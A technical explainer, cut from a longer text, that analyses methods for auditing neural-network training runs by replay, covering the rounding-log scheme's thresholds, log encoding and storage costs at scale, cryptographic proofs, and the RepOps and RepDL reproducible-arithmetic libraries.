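Besides what any replay requires, an auditor who challenges the run needs the rounding amount b and the log. The auditor repeats the run on its own chip and reads one log entry for each value it rounds. Both parties start with the same weights and batch, so the first layer receives identical inputs on both chips, and any difference in its outputs arises within that layer. If rounding and correction remove that difference, the second layer also receives identical inputs, and so on through the run. Differences therefore don't accumulate, and the method only has to remove those that arise within a single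 layer.

For the same reason, the log has to cover every layer, even when a client pays to adjust only a small part of the network. An uncorrected difference in a frozen layer would reach the trained weights through the layers after it.

The published pseudocode has no separate line for weight gradients. These are also long sums and can differ between chips, so an implementation should round and log them too. Otherwise the two parties' weights would differ slightly in FP64, and the differences could build up over many steps. The rounding after each layer would hide most of them during training, but the parties' copies of a weight could eventually fall on opposite sides of a rounding midpoint when they are converted for the checkpoint hash.

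The trainer being audited supplies the log, so a dishonest trainer could record false rounding directions. Each entry can move a value by at most one grid spacing.

### Why the log needs an "ignore" entry

On the decimal grid, suppose the trainer computes 2.3499 and the auditor computes 2.3501. The trainer rounds to 2.3 and logs "down", because the value lies 0.0499 above that grid point. The auditor rounds to 2.4, then reads "down" in the log and corrects the result to 2.3. If the two values are swapped, the trainer rounds to 2.4 and logs "up", and the auditor corrects 2.3 to 2.4.

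Now suppose the trainer has 2.3001 and the auditor has 2.2999. Both round to 2.3, but the trainer rounds down and the auditor rounds up. If the trainer logged "down", the auditor would follow the rule and replace 2.3 with 2.2, creating an error of a full grid spacing where the two had already agreed. The threshold prevents this by having the trainer log "ignore", since 2.3001 is only 0.0001 from its grid point.

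In the FP16 example, the trainer's value lies exactly halfway between two grid points, as far from its rounded value as possible. Any usable threshold is smaller than this distance, so the trainer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor can round the same way.

### How large the threshold may be

If the threshold is too small, it allows false corrections, as with 2.3001 and 2.2999. If it is too large, the trainer writes "ignore" for values such as 2.3499, where the auditor needs the direction. Srivastava and colleagues state conditions on the threshold without deriving them. The derivation below is not theirs and gives stricter conditions.

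Let d be the largest possible distance between the trainer's value x and the auditor's value y. Assume the grid points near x and y are evenly spaced, which holds except next to a power of two.

A false correction can only happen when both values round to the same grid point g but lie on opposite sides of it. If x lies at distance a from g and y at distance b, then a + b ≤ d. Since b is greater than 0, a is smaller than d. The trainer writes a direction only if a > t. A threshold of at least d therefore rules out every false correction:

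t ≥ d.

A missed correction happens when the values round to different grid points but the trainer writes "ignore". A midpoint then lies between x and y, so x is at most d away from it. The midpoint is e/2 from the trainer's grid point, which puts x at least e/2 − d from its rounded value. The trainer is sure to write a direction if the threshold is smaller than this:

t < e/2 − d.

Both conditions together require d ≤ t < e/2 − d. Such a t exists only if

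d < e/4.

Two chips may thus differ by up to a quarter of the grid spacing, and t = e/4 works for every d below that limit. On the decimal grid, where e is 0.1, if the chips differ by at most 0.0002, t can be anywhere from 0.0002 to just under 0.0498. If they can differ by 0.03, no threshold works, because t would have to be at least 0.03 and also below 0.02.

The paper's conditions, d < e and d < 2t, do not exclude every failure. For example, e = 0.1, d = 0.02 and t = 0.012 satisfy both. If the trainer has 2.315 and the auditor has 2.298, both values round to 2.3. The trainer's value is 0.015 above the grid point, which is more than the threshold t, so the trainer logs "down". The auditor rounded up, so this log entry makes it change its result to 2.2, and an honest run fails the audit.

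The condition d < 2t would prevent this if the auditor also checked whether its own value was within t of a grid point, because two values on opposite sides of a grid point, each more than t away, must be more than 2t apart. In the example, the auditor would find that 2.298 is only 0.002 from 2.3 and disregard the entry. The published correction rule does not include this check. Adding it would require almost no extra computation and would raise the largest tolerable divergence from e/4 to e/3, since t would then only have to satisfy d/2 ≤ t < e/2 − d.

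The difference between the two sets of conditions may matter little for the settings in the paper. Srivastava and colleagues assume that no layer's outputs diverge by more than a quarter of an FP32 spacing, and they report that thresholds above that amount suffice in practice. The stricter derivation gives the same limits when rounding to FP32.

### Can anyone bound the divergence?

Everything so far depends on d, the largest divergence that a layer can produce. Srivastava and colleagues argue that suitable bounds exist because there are only finitely many floating-point numbers. This guarantees that a largest divergence exists for each layer and pair of chips, but that divergence may not be smaller than a quarter of the grid spacing. Even a small layer has far too many possible inputs to find it by trying them all. Arun and colleagues object that the method assumes, without any guarantee,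 that floating-point errors always stay in the extra bits of the higher precision.

A small sum shows that the objection is correct. Suppose a layer adds 1, −1 and 2^−60 in FP64. If the chip adds 1 and −1 first, the result is 2^−60. If it adds 1 and 2^−60 first, that sum rounds to 1, and the result is 0. The difference is tiny, but FP32 numbers near 2^−60 are only 2^−83 apart, so the two results differ by 2^23 grid spacings. FP32 can represent 2^−60 exactly, so a trainer who gets 2^−60 logs "ignore", and an auditor who gets 0 keeps 0. No threshold fixes this, because the extra bits were lost when the large terms cancelled.

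Less extreme cancellation has the same effect to a lesser degree. The rounding errors in a sum depend on the size of its terms, while the grid spacing depends on the size of the result. When the result is many millions of times smaller than the terms, the divergence can approach or exceed the grid spacing.

Most of these mismatches should do no harm. The next layer typically adds the tiny value to much larger ones, so the mismatch changes the sum by no more than an ordinary FP64 rounding error, and the next rounding usually removes it. A mismatch in a value of normal size is more dangerous because it is a full FP32 spacing, which the next layer can pass on to many of its outputs.

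Sign changes can also turn a tiny mismatch into a large one. ReLU, a common operation in image classifiers, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. In the backward pass, it passes the gradient back only where the input was positive. If cancellation leaves the trainer with a very small positive input and the auditor with a very small negative one, the trainer passes the gradient back and the auditor passes back 0. A logged correction cannot fix this, because it moves a value by only one very small grid spacing. This should be very rare, since the input has to lie within a few rounding errors of zero, but a proof that honest runs always pass would have to rule it out.

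### Fitting the threshold to each layer

A larger threshold t also makes the log compress better, because more entries are "ignore" and long runs of identical entries take little space. If the distance from x to its grid point is uniformly distributed between 0 and e/2, the share of entries that carry a direction is 1 − 2t/e. That share is half at t = e/4 and almost zero when t is just below e/2.

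A convolution computes long sums of products, so its outputs can diverge considerably between chips, while a normalization's outputs usually diverge less. Srivastava and colleagues therefore fit the threshold t separately for each kind of layer. They select two GPU types, generate a random input, run the layer on both GPUs in FP64 and round the outputs. Whenever two outputs round to different grid points, they record how far each was from its own rounded value. After many inputs, they use a binary search to look for the largest t that does not exceed any recorded distance. The initial bounds of the search are a quarter of an FP32 spacing and half the spacing of the chosen grid.

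The published pseudocode seems to contain a slip here. It scales the threshold by the exponent of the recorded distance, so no distance could fail the test. The comparison makes sense if the scale comes from the layer's output, as it does when the trainer writes the log.

The next table gives the thresholds that the search found for rounding to FP32. The last two columns are calculated from these thresholds, assuming that distances are evenly distributed. The number of bits is the theoretical minimum per entry if entries are independent.

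| Layer | Fitted threshold, in grid spacings | Entries with a direction | Minimum bits per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D convolution | 0.305 | 39% | 1.35 |
| Linear layer | 0.465 | 7% | 0.44 |
| Batch normalization | 0.499 | 0.2% | 0.02 |
| Layer normalization | 0.499 | 0.2% | 0.02 |

The value for convolutions is surprisingly low. If the search stopped there because of a recorded case, one GPU produced an output about 0.195 grid spacings from the midpoint, and the other GPU's result for the same output fell on the other side. The two results would then have differed by at least 100 million FP64 spacings, whereas the rate of corrections suggests an average difference of a few dozen. The typical difference is therefore a poor guide to the largest one. Cancellation could explain such outliers.

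The fitted thresholds leave no margin for cases outside the search sample. Suppose the search sets the threshold for the decimal grid to 0.045 because every sampled pair that rounded to different values lay within 0.005 of a midpoint. During training, the trainer gets 2.344 and the auditor gets 2.351. The trainer rounds to 2.3 and logs "ignore", because its value is 0.044 from the grid point. The auditor rounds to 2.4 and, because of the "ignore" entry, keeps that result. If the difference survives the following layers, the next checkpoint hashes disagree, and the audit flags that part of the run. The trainer has followed the procedure, but nothing in its log explains the mismatch. With t = 0.025, a quarter of the spacing, the trainer would have logged "down" and the audit would have continued.

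More sampling reduces this risk slowly. If a search tests a billion outputs and finds no case that the threshold would miss, the usual 95% confidence limit on the rate of misses is 3 per billion. At that limit, a run with 10^13 rounded values could still have up to 30,000 misses, though it may have none. The random inputs may also differ from the values in training, where cancellation may be more or less frequent. A GPU type that was absent from the search may also diverge more.

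The search also makes poor use of its samples, because it records only outputs that round differently on the two GPUs. If that happens to a few values in every hundred million, nearly all the outputs are ignored. Recording the distance between the two GPUs' results for every output would show large divergences even when no midpoint lies between them. The trainer could then set the threshold somewhat below e/2 minus the largest recorded distance.

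Methods that accept small differences instead of removing them also have to set their limits from a sample of honest runs. *OVIG* (2026) measures how far gradients differ between GPUs during the first 100 steps and rejects later steps that exceed this range. With the limits as measured, it rejected up to 0.433% of 3,000 honest later steps. For actual use, it multiplies the limits by three.

A rounding log could have a similar margin if the trainer kept t near e/4, where the method tolerates the largest divergence, but the log would compress less well. Srivastava and colleagues describe the savings from compression as mild next to those from their encoding of the entries, so a trainer who worries about a false accusation has good reason to accept a larger log.

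### Five entries in one byte

A log entry has three possible values, while a byte can represent 256. Storing each entry in its own byte would waste most of the space. Five entries have 3^5 = 243 possible combinations, so they fit into a single byte. The trainer reads them as the digits of a number in base 3:

byte = c_1 + 3c_2 + 9c_3 + 27c_4 + 81c_5

where each c is 0, 1 or 2. The entries "down, ignore, up, ignore, ignore" become 0 + 3 + 18 + 27 + 81 = 129. To recover them, the auditor divides by 3 repeatedly and reads the remainders. Five "ignore" entries always give 121, so a long stretch of them becomes a row of identical bytes, which an ordinary compression program such as zip can shorten.

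This packing takes 1.6 bits per entry. The minimum is log2(3), or about 1.58 bits, if the three possible values are equally frequent and the entries are independent. A GPU can pack the entries quickly, and packing reduced the log by 77% in practice compared with one byte per entry. Recording the FP32 outputs would take 32 bits per value, 20 times as much as the packed log.

The log could take even less space before compression, and would not need a threshold, if the trainer recorded only the last mantissa bit kept in each rounded value. This alternative is not in the paper, but it follows from the same arithmetic. Neighbouring grid points always differ in that bit, so the auditor would take the two grid points on either side of its own value and choose the one with the recorded bit. On the decimal grid, whether the last digit is odd or even serves the same purpose. If the trainer rounds 2.3499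 to 2.3, it records "odd", and an auditor with 2.3501 chooses 2.3 over 2.4. If the trainer has 2.3001 and the auditor has 2.2999, the entry is again "odd", and the auditor chooses 2.3 over 2.2.

This would work whenever the divergence is below e/2, which is twice the limit for the three-valued log, and it would take one bit per value. But those bits would look almost random, so they would hardly compress. The three-valued log can become smaller if nearly all its entries are "ignore", but that requires thresholds close to e/2, where an unforeseen divergence is most likely to make an honest run fail.

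Either log grows with the number of values that pass between layers, so it becomes large in any long run. Srivastava and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and Badash and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the original paper, later named the storage requirements as the method's drawback. *TAO* (2025) also lists performance overhead and engineering effort. The auditor uses only a tiny fraction of the entries, however, and Srivastava and colleagues suggest that future work could reliably predict which values two chips cannot round differently and leave those out of the log. That prediction would again require a trustworthy bound on how far the chips' results can diverge.

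## What the rounding log achieved in tests, and its cost at scale

Srivastava and colleagues tested the rounding log on two training jobs. They trained ResNet-50 from random weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small labelled images, in batches of 64. After 100 epochs (passes through the data), the model classified 90.7% of the test images correctly. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 for one epoch on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare, in batches of eight sequences of 64 tokens. The trainer and the auditor each used an A40, a Titan Xp or an RTX 2080 Ti GPU, and the tests covered every pairing.

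With the log, the auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly for both models and every GPU pairing. Rounding alone had not prevented divergence, so the exact match is good evidence that the corrections work. But all three GPUs run FP64 on their ordinary arithmetic units, so the tests did not cover the less predictable rounding of tensor cores.

### Running time and the price of FP64

The table shows the time for one training step, with the ratio to the baseline in brackets.

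| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer | 28 s (1.17) | 11 s (1.38) |
| Auditor | 31 s (1.29) | 13.5 s (1.69) |

Srivastava and colleagues do not give the baseline's precision. They say only that it had no rounding and no disk access, which suggests that it also ran in FP64 and differed only in leaving out the rounding and the log. They also list the slowness of higher precision as a limitation of the method, which suggests that the ratios of 1.2 to 1.4 do not include it.

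These times do not settle the question, because an optimised implementation could have quite different ratios. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token, a GPT-2 step with 512 tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^11 operations. An RTX 2080 Ti can do roughly 0.4 trillion FP64 operations per second, so at full speed the step would take about one second, and far less in FP32. The baseline took eight seconds, so most of that time probably went to something other than arithmetic. Srivastava and colleagues call their code a non-optimised prototype.

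How much FP64 slows training depends on the precision the client would otherwise use. According to NVIDIA's data sheets, the A100 peaks at 19.5 trillion operations per second both in ordinary FP32 and in FP64 on its tensor cores, and the H100 at 67 trillion in both. A client who wants an FP32 model might therefore lose little speed on these GPUs, although FP64 numbers take twice the memory. But developers usually train large language models in BF16 or lower precision. In BF16, the A100 reaches 312 trillion operations per second and the H100 about 990 trillion. A step that consists mostly of matrix multiplication would therefore take about 15 times as long in FP64 as in BF16, before the trainer rounds or logs anything.

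Arun and colleagues concede that the rounding log has lower overhead than their own library, RepOps, which takes 1.6 times as long as ordinary FP32 training for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. But if the rounding log's overhead was measured against FP64 training, the two figures are not comparable, and the log's overhead may not be lower.

### How many log entries the auditor used

When rounding to FP32, the auditor made an average of 25 corrections per step for ResNet-50 (15 in the forward pass and 10 in the backward pass) and 21 for GPT-2 (2 and 19). At one byte per entry, the log took 456 MB and 92 MB per step, so it had about 456 million and 92 million entries. The shares that the auditor used were therefore

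25 / 456,000,000 ≈ 5.5 × 10^−8 for ResNet-50 and

21 / 92,000,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^−7 for GPT-2.

This is 5 to 6 entries per hundred million for ResNet-50 and 23 for GPT-2. The paper gives 2 and 9, both too low by a factor of about 2.5. The first version, which Srivastava and colleagues released in March 2024, has the same counts and percentages. The recomputed rates imply mean divergences of about 29 and 123 FP64 spacings, rather than the 11 and 48 that the printed rates implied.

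The rate formula predicts that the number of corrections halves with each mantissa bit dropped. The next table compares this prediction with the measured average number of corrections per step, summed over the forward and backward passes.

| Bits kept (b) | 32 | 31 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 27 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, measured | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, predicted | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
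| GPT-2, measured | 21 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2, predicted | 21 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The number of corrections ResNet-50 needs closely matches the prediction down to 29 bits, then falls below it. For GPT-2, the number drops by a factor of seven from 32 to 31 bits. Nearly all of that drop comes from the backward pass, where the average at 32 bits was 19 with a spread of 13, so a few unusual steps may have raised the average. The counts at 31 and 30 bits imply mean divergences of 36 and 79 FP64 spacings instead of 123, so the estimate for GPT-2 is uncertain by a factor of about three.

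When Srivastava and colleagues rounded more coarsely, to 26 bits, they saw no change in the models' accuracy and only a small change in test loss, but training took longer.

### The log compared with saved weights

With five entries packed into each byte, the log took 105 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 22 MB for GPT-2. Zip compression reduced it to 96 MB and 20 MB, or to 91 MB and 18 MB when the parties rounded to 26 bits.

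Zip compressed the logs surprisingly little, to 91% of their packed size. With the threshold fitted to linear layers, only 7% of entries have a rounding direction. If all of GPT-2's entries came from such layers, an efficient code would need about 5 MB per step. With a fixed threshold of a quarter of the grid spacing, half of the entries have a direction, and the log needs at least 1.5 bits per entry. That is 94% of the 1.6 bits each entry takes when packed, close to the measured 91%. The tested logs therefore seem to have contained many more directions than the fitted thresholds imply.

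Srivastava and colleagues compare their log with proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme by Jia and others in which the trainer saves the weights for later comparison. Saving GPT-2 would take 2.78 GB per step, about 140 times as much as the log. The 2.78 GB is close to the size of 117 million weights and two optimizer values for each, all in FP64. Saving only the weights, in FP32, would take 0.47 GB, about 23 times as much as the log.

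The advantage also depends on the very small batch. Saved weights take the same space whatever the batch size, but the log grows with the number of tokens in a step. At 22 MB for 512 tokens, it would outgrow GPT-2's FP32 weights at about 11,000 tokens per step and the full 2.78 GB at about 65,000. Pretraining batches often contain millions of tokens. For ResNet-50, the packed log was already larger than the FP32 weights, which take 92 MB.

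Arun and colleagues also object to the size of the logs, but they attribute the 18 MB per step to a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, when the tested model had 117 million. This mistake understates the log's size relative to the model. The larger model has 48 blocks of width 1,600, while the tested one has 12 blocks of width 768. If the log grows with the number of blocks times their width, the larger model would need about 150 MB for the same 512 tokens.

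### An 8-billion-parameter model

The same rule gives a rough estimate for a modern language model. GPT-2's log had 92 million entries for 512 tokens, or about 180,000 per token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 blocks of width 4,096. It would therefore need about

180,000 × (32 × 4,096) / (12 × 768) ≈ 2.6 million entries per token,

or 2.6 × 10^18 entries for every trillion training tokens. With five entries per byte, that is 520 petabytes. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, for which the log would take nearly 8 exabytes. The FP32 weights take 32 gigabytes.

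This estimate assumes that the parties round only the output of attention. If they also rounded the attention score for every pair of tokens, the log would grow by about 4 million entries per token in the forward pass alone for texts of 8,192 tokens. In the GPT-2 test, which used only 64 tokens per sequence, those scores would have added little to the log.

The trainer could keep a much smaller, sparse log by recording the position and rounding direction only of values near a midpoint, where the two chips may round in different directions. If the chips differ by at most d and the grid spacing is e, the trainer has to record every value within d of a midpoint, or a share 2d/e of all values. The table gives minimum log sizes for several choices, using GPT-2's mean divergence of 123 FP64 spacings.

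| What the trainer records | Share of values with a direction | Log per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| An entry for every value, packed | Depends on the threshold | 520 PB |
| Values near a midpoint, by the threshold fitted to linear layers | 7% | 140 PB |
| Values within 1,000 mean divergences of a midpoint | 0.046% | 2 PB |
| Only the values that the auditor corrects | 0.000023% | 1.8 TB |

The trainer cannot produce the smallest log without knowing where the auditor's chip will round differently. A margin of 1,000 times the mean divergence may be too narrow. If an observed divergence determined the linear-layer threshold, as may have happened for convolutions, the two GPUs' results differed in that case by at least 19 million FP64 spacings, more than 100,000 times the mean. Longer sums in a larger model would probably increase the divergences.

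Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees a bound on the divergence, and this objection matters more at this scale than it did in the tests. The 100 epochs of ResNet-50 involved 78,125 steps and about 3.6 × 10^13 rounded values. Even if none of them caused a lasting mismatch, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 3 in 3.6 × 10^13. The tests were therefore too small to rule out more than 200,000 failures over a trillion tokens on the larger model, though the true number may be zero.

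The trainer could avoid most of the storage by writing the log only on request, although the published method does not include this option. During the original run, the trainer would still apply the rounding but not log it, use deterministic kernels and save occasional checkpoints. If an auditor challenged an interval, the trainer would rerun it on the same type of GPU and log the rounding. The log for one step with 4 million tokens would take up about 2 terabytes. The drawbacks are that the trainer would have to repeat some of its work and keep the original hardware and software available, and that it would write the log after learning of the audit.

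### Cryptographic proofs instead of an auditor

A cryptographic proof would make the replay unnecessary. The trainer computes a short proof that it ran the declared program, and anyone can check it easily. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the data or the model. The rounding log, by contrast, requires an auditor whom everyone trusts and to whom the trainer is willing to show its weights.

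In 2024, this stronger guarantee took a lot of computing time. A protocol by Abbaszadeh and others took 22 minutes to prove one training step of a simplified VGG-11, an image classifier, with 10 million parameters and a batch of 16 images. (Arun and colleagues give about 15 minutes for a step under the same protocol.) Srivastava and colleagues trained and audited a step of the full VGG-11 in 6 seconds, 220 times as fast as the 22-minute proof. For a single step, the proof took up 1.36 MB and the log 1.2 MB. The log grows with every step, but the protocol builds its proof incrementally to avoid such growth.

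For logistic regression, a much simpler model, a proof system by Garg and others needed 72 seconds and 350 MB for one pass through 262,144 examples, while the rounding log needed 7 seconds and 106 KB. The 72 seconds exclude a preparatory phase of unreported length, so the real time difference is larger.

The comparison with secure multi-party computation, in which the client and the trainer compute jointly without revealing their secrets to each other, looks less reliable. Under a protocol by Gupta and others, a forward pass of GPT-2 on one input takes 0.96 seconds and 0.37 GB of communication. From this, Srivastava and colleagues estimate that their GPT-2 training step would take 983 seconds and 189 GB. That time is about 40 times the 24.5 seconds their trainer and auditor take together. They doubled both figures to account for the backward pass, then must have multiplied the time by 512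 and the data by about 256. But the batch's 512 tokens form only eight sequences. If the 0.96 seconds covers a whole sequence, the estimate for the step falls to about 15 seconds.

Proofs have since been extended to larger models, but only for parts of the task. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) surveys the existing systems. VeriLoRA can prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning for a model with 13 billion parameters in about 250 seconds on an A100. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The only system the survey lists for full training is zkDL, which handles models with tens of millions of parameters. The survey also cites an estimate that proving a large training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

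These proofs work in finite fields, where addition is exact and associative, so the trainer first has to convert the model to fixed-point numbers. A valid proof therefore concerns a slightly different computation from the one on the GPU and does not check the bits that the GPU computed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove randomly chosen parts of the actual BF16 and FP32 arithmetic instead. They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months and estimate the trainer's overhead at 2% to 10%, excluding proof generation.

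Nobody has measured that overhead for the whole design, and the plan lists thirteen open problems. The design's largest overhead comes from deterministic execution on the trainer's own machines, at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. If challenged, the trainer would rerun the step from saved weights on its own GPUs, so the auditor would not need the same chip. However, replay is currently the only practical way to check the exact computation for full training of any sizeable model.

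### Low precision and many GPUs

Arun and colleagues also argue that the rounding log does not suit the low-precision formats in which developers now train. The log does require computing in a higher precision and then rounding, but for a BF16 model the higher precision need not be FP64. Tensor cores multiply BF16 numbers and add the products in roughly FP32 precision, so the parties could round those sums to BF16 with almost no loss of arithmetic speed.

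The difficulty is that FP32 has far fewer spare bits. One BF16 spacing contains only 2^16, or 65,536, FP32 spacings, whereas one FP32 spacing contains 2^29 FP64 spacings. If the chips' results differ by 123 spacings of the format they compute in, as in the GPT-2 estimate, the share of values that round apart rises to

123 / 65,536 ≈ 0.19%,

or about one in 530. The next table applies the same assumption to the 8-billion-parameter model. The third column expresses the log's limit, a quarter of the grid spacing, as a multiple of the mean divergence.

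| Computed in, rounded to | Values that round apart, per trillion tokens | Largest tolerable divergence | Peak speed on an A100, relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, FP32 | 6 × 10^11 | 1.1 million times the mean | 1/16 |
| FP64, BF16 | 9 million | 70 billion times the mean | 1/16 |
| FP32, BF16 | 5 × 10^15 | 133 times the mean | 1 |

Computing in FP64 and rounding to BF16 leaves very few ambiguous values but gives up most of the GPU's speed. Computing in FP32 keeps the speed, but outliers as small as 133 times the mean can defeat the corrections, and cancellation can easily produce them. Badash and colleagues found that tensor cores cut off the low bits during addition instead of rounding to the nearest value, so they may also diverge more than this calculation assumes. Arun and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems right for fast BF16 training, although the narrow margin for error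 is a larger problem than the lack of a higher precision.

Srivastava and colleagues leave the problems of training on many GPUs to future work. When GPUs add up their gradients, the parties would have to round and log the totals too. This would add one log entry per parameter at each step, or about 1.6 GB per step for 8 billion parameters, which is small compared with the 2 terabytes for the layer outputs of a large batch. But sending gradients in FP64 would take four times as much network traffic as sending them in BF16. Under tensor parallelism, the parties would have to combine the partial sums before rounding, because an auditor with a different number of GPUs would not have the same partial sums to correct.

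In their 2026 work, Badash and colleagues reproduced the chip's arithmetic rather than extending the log to newer GPUs, and they left distributed training for later. RepOps needs no log and in principle works in any precision, but the version that Arun and colleagues tested supports only FP32 on a single GPU.

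## Fixing the order of every operation: RepOps and Verde

RepOps, short for Reproducible Operators, makes every chip add numbers in the same order, so the parties don't need a rounding log to correct the differences that arise when each chip uses its own order. The company Gensyn presented it in 2025 together with Verde, a procedure for settling disputes about training runs. Gensyn is building a market where anyone can offer computing power, and Arun and colleagues want it to include hardware from data centres down to MacBooks. Gensyn therefore cannot expect every auditor to own the same type of GPU as the trainer.

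RepOps relies on the IEEE 754 standard, which fixes the result of each addition and multiplication. A sum with a fixed grouping therefore gives the same result on any CPU or GPU that supports FP32, as NVIDIA notes in its guide to floating-point arithmetic.

### One order for each sum

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in a neural network, so Arun and colleagues use it to explain the method. Multiplying a matrix A with M rows and K columns by a matrix B with K rows and N columns gives M × N entries:

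C_ij = A_i1 B_1j + A_i2 B_2j + … + A_iK B_Kj.

A simple program computes them with three nested loops. The outer loop runs over the rows i, the middle loop over the columns j, and the inner loop over the K products that make up one entry. Only the inner loop adds numbers together, so RepOps always runs it in sequence. With K = 4, every chip computes

((A_i1 B_1j + A_i2 B_2j) + A_i3 B_3j) + A_i4 B_4j.

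Different entries of the result are never added together, so a chip can compute them in any order or at the same time. If the result has four entries, a GPU can compute each one in a separate thread while an ordinary processor computes them one by one, and both will round the same intermediate sums.

Kernels usually compute the result in tiles, and the best tile size depends on how much fast memory the GPU has. RepOps can use different tiles on different GPUs as long as the tiles don't regroup the sums. According to the *Internals* page of Gensyn's current documentation, the number of rows and columns in a tile varies between GPUs, but the number of products that a kernel processes at a time is the same everywhere.

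RepOps treats other operators the same way. It parallelizes all work that cannot affect the order of a sum. Within a sum, it either adds serially or makes threads wait for one another so that they add in a fixed order.

### Exponentials, sines and rearranged formulas

Fixing the order of summation does not make a whole model reproducible, because some of its arithmetic goes beyond addition and multiplication. Attention uses exponentials, many models encode a word's position with sines and cosines, and some activation functions use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) points out that mathematical libraries do not have to round such functions correctly, so libraries on different platforms return different results.

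A library has to approximate these functions, for example by adding the first few terms of a series:

e = 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + 1/120 + …

Suppose two libraries sum the same series, rounding to three significant digits after each addition. One stops after five terms and returns 2.71, while the other stops after six and returns 2.72. Both rounded every addition correctly, but their results differ because they ran different programs. Real libraries agree much more closely, but even a difference in the last bit changes a checkpoint hash.

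One solution is to run the same approximation on every chip, with the same basic operations in the same order. Arun and colleagues rewrote exp, sin, cos and tanh to control the order of operations. Another solution is correct rounding, which means returning the representable number closest to the exact value. In the example, that number is 2.72, because e is 2.718…. Two libraries that round correctly return the same result even if they use different approximations. Gensyn now describes its versions of these functions as correctly rounded.

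RepOps takes its approach from RepDL, a Microsoft Research library. Arun and colleagues, citing a 2023 version, credit RepDL as the first open-source library they know of that made operators reproducible by controlling the order of operations. According to *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025), the library rounds basic operations and functions correctly and combines them in a fixed order.

The second rule also covers formulas that are equal on paper. Batch normalization computes

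y = ((x − μ) / s) × w + b,

where μ is the mean of the inputs, s is roughly their standard deviation, and w and b are learned numbers. Some libraries compute (w / s) × (x − μ) + b instead. Take x − μ = 1, w = s = 3 and b = 0, and round to three significant digits. The first formula gives 0.333 × 3 = 0.999, and the second gives exactly 1. RepDL gives each version its own name and turns off the compiler options that would rearrange a formula.

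Dividing by 10 can give different results on different devices. The code repository of Microsoft's *RepDL* lists this division among the PyTorch operations that vary even in deterministic mode. One possible reason is that some kernels multiply by 0.1 instead, which is faster. In FP64, 3 / 10 gives 0.3 but 3 × 0.1 gives 0.30000000000000004.

The repository includes a program that trains a small handwritten-digit classifier and produces the same hash of the trained weights on different devices. The library covers only some of PyTorch's functions, and Microsoft offers it for academic use only. Xie and colleagues expect it to slow training mildly but report no timings, so the evidence on speed comes from RepOps.

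### Running time in FP32

Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch, which used NVIDIA's optimised cuDNN library. Both computed in FP32. The table shows how much longer RepOps took than PyTorch. For training, it gives the largest slowdown across batch sizes from 2 to 8.

| GPU | Model | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4 (16 GB) | DistilBERT | 74% | 258% |
| T4 (16 GB) | Llama-1B | 218% | 374% |
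| A100 (40 GB) | DistilBERT | 84% | 312% |
| A100 (40 GB) | Llama-1B | 58% | 67% |
| A100 (80 GB) | Llama-8B | 98% | 126% (LoRA fine-tuning) |

An overhead of 374% means that training took 4.74 times as long. DistilBERT is a small language model with 66 million parameters.

The paper gives conflicting figures for RepOps' overhead on matrix multiplication alone. The introduction puts it below 30% for dimensions above 1,024, the method section at 30% to 60%, and the benchmark section at 60% to 70% on an RTX 3090 and about 35% on a T4. The benchmark figures are the most specific, but they are favourable to RepOps because Arun and colleagues tried many kernel settings for each size and GPU and kept the fastest.

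The overhead is much higher for small matrices, about 200% at a size of 256. In a fast kernel, each thread computes a block of entries so that it can reuse the numbers it loads. A 256 by 256 result has 65,536 entries, so blocks of 8 by 8 occupy only 1,024 threads, while an RTX 3090 has more than 10,000 cores. An ordinary library can use split-K to occupy the idle cores, but RepOps cannot, because that would change the accumulation order.

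Xie and colleagues argue that sequential sums are efficient whenever there are more sums than cores. By that rule, 65,536 sums should be enough for any of these GPUs, so the measured 200% suggests that having more sums than cores does not guarantee efficiency. RepDL also offers pairwise summation, which adds in a fixed tree, as TBIK does. Summing 256 terms then takes 8 rounds instead of 255 successive additions. Every chip can follow this tree, but the result may differ from the sequential one, so the training recipe has to specify which order to use.

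Smaller matrices probably explain much of DistilBERT's high overhead, and may also explain why the overhead is higher in training than in inference. For example, with a 768 by 768 weight matrix, which matches DistilBERT's width, and a batch of 4,096 tokens, the multiplication in the forward pass consists of 3.1 million sums of 768 products each. The gradient of the weights consists of only 590,000 sums of 4,096 products each, so fewer sums can run in parallel and each takes longer. Arun and colleagues also mention that DistilBERT uses several operators they had not optimised.

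LoRA fine-tuning could have the same problem. If one of its added matrices is 16 by 4,096, the gradient has only 65,536 entries, the same number as in the 256 by 256 case. But Llama-8B also had a higher overhead than Llama-1B in inference, at least on the A100, so larger models do not always have lower overhead.

Matrix multiplication accounts for only part of the overhead. The T4 had the lower overhead for large matrices but the highest for training Llama-1B, which Arun and colleagues attribute to its limited memory. Training in FP32 with Adam, a common optimizer that keeps two extra values per weight, takes 16 bytes per parameter, so a billion parameters already fill the T4's 16 GB. The 374% overhead may therefore come more from handling memory than from fixing the order of additions.

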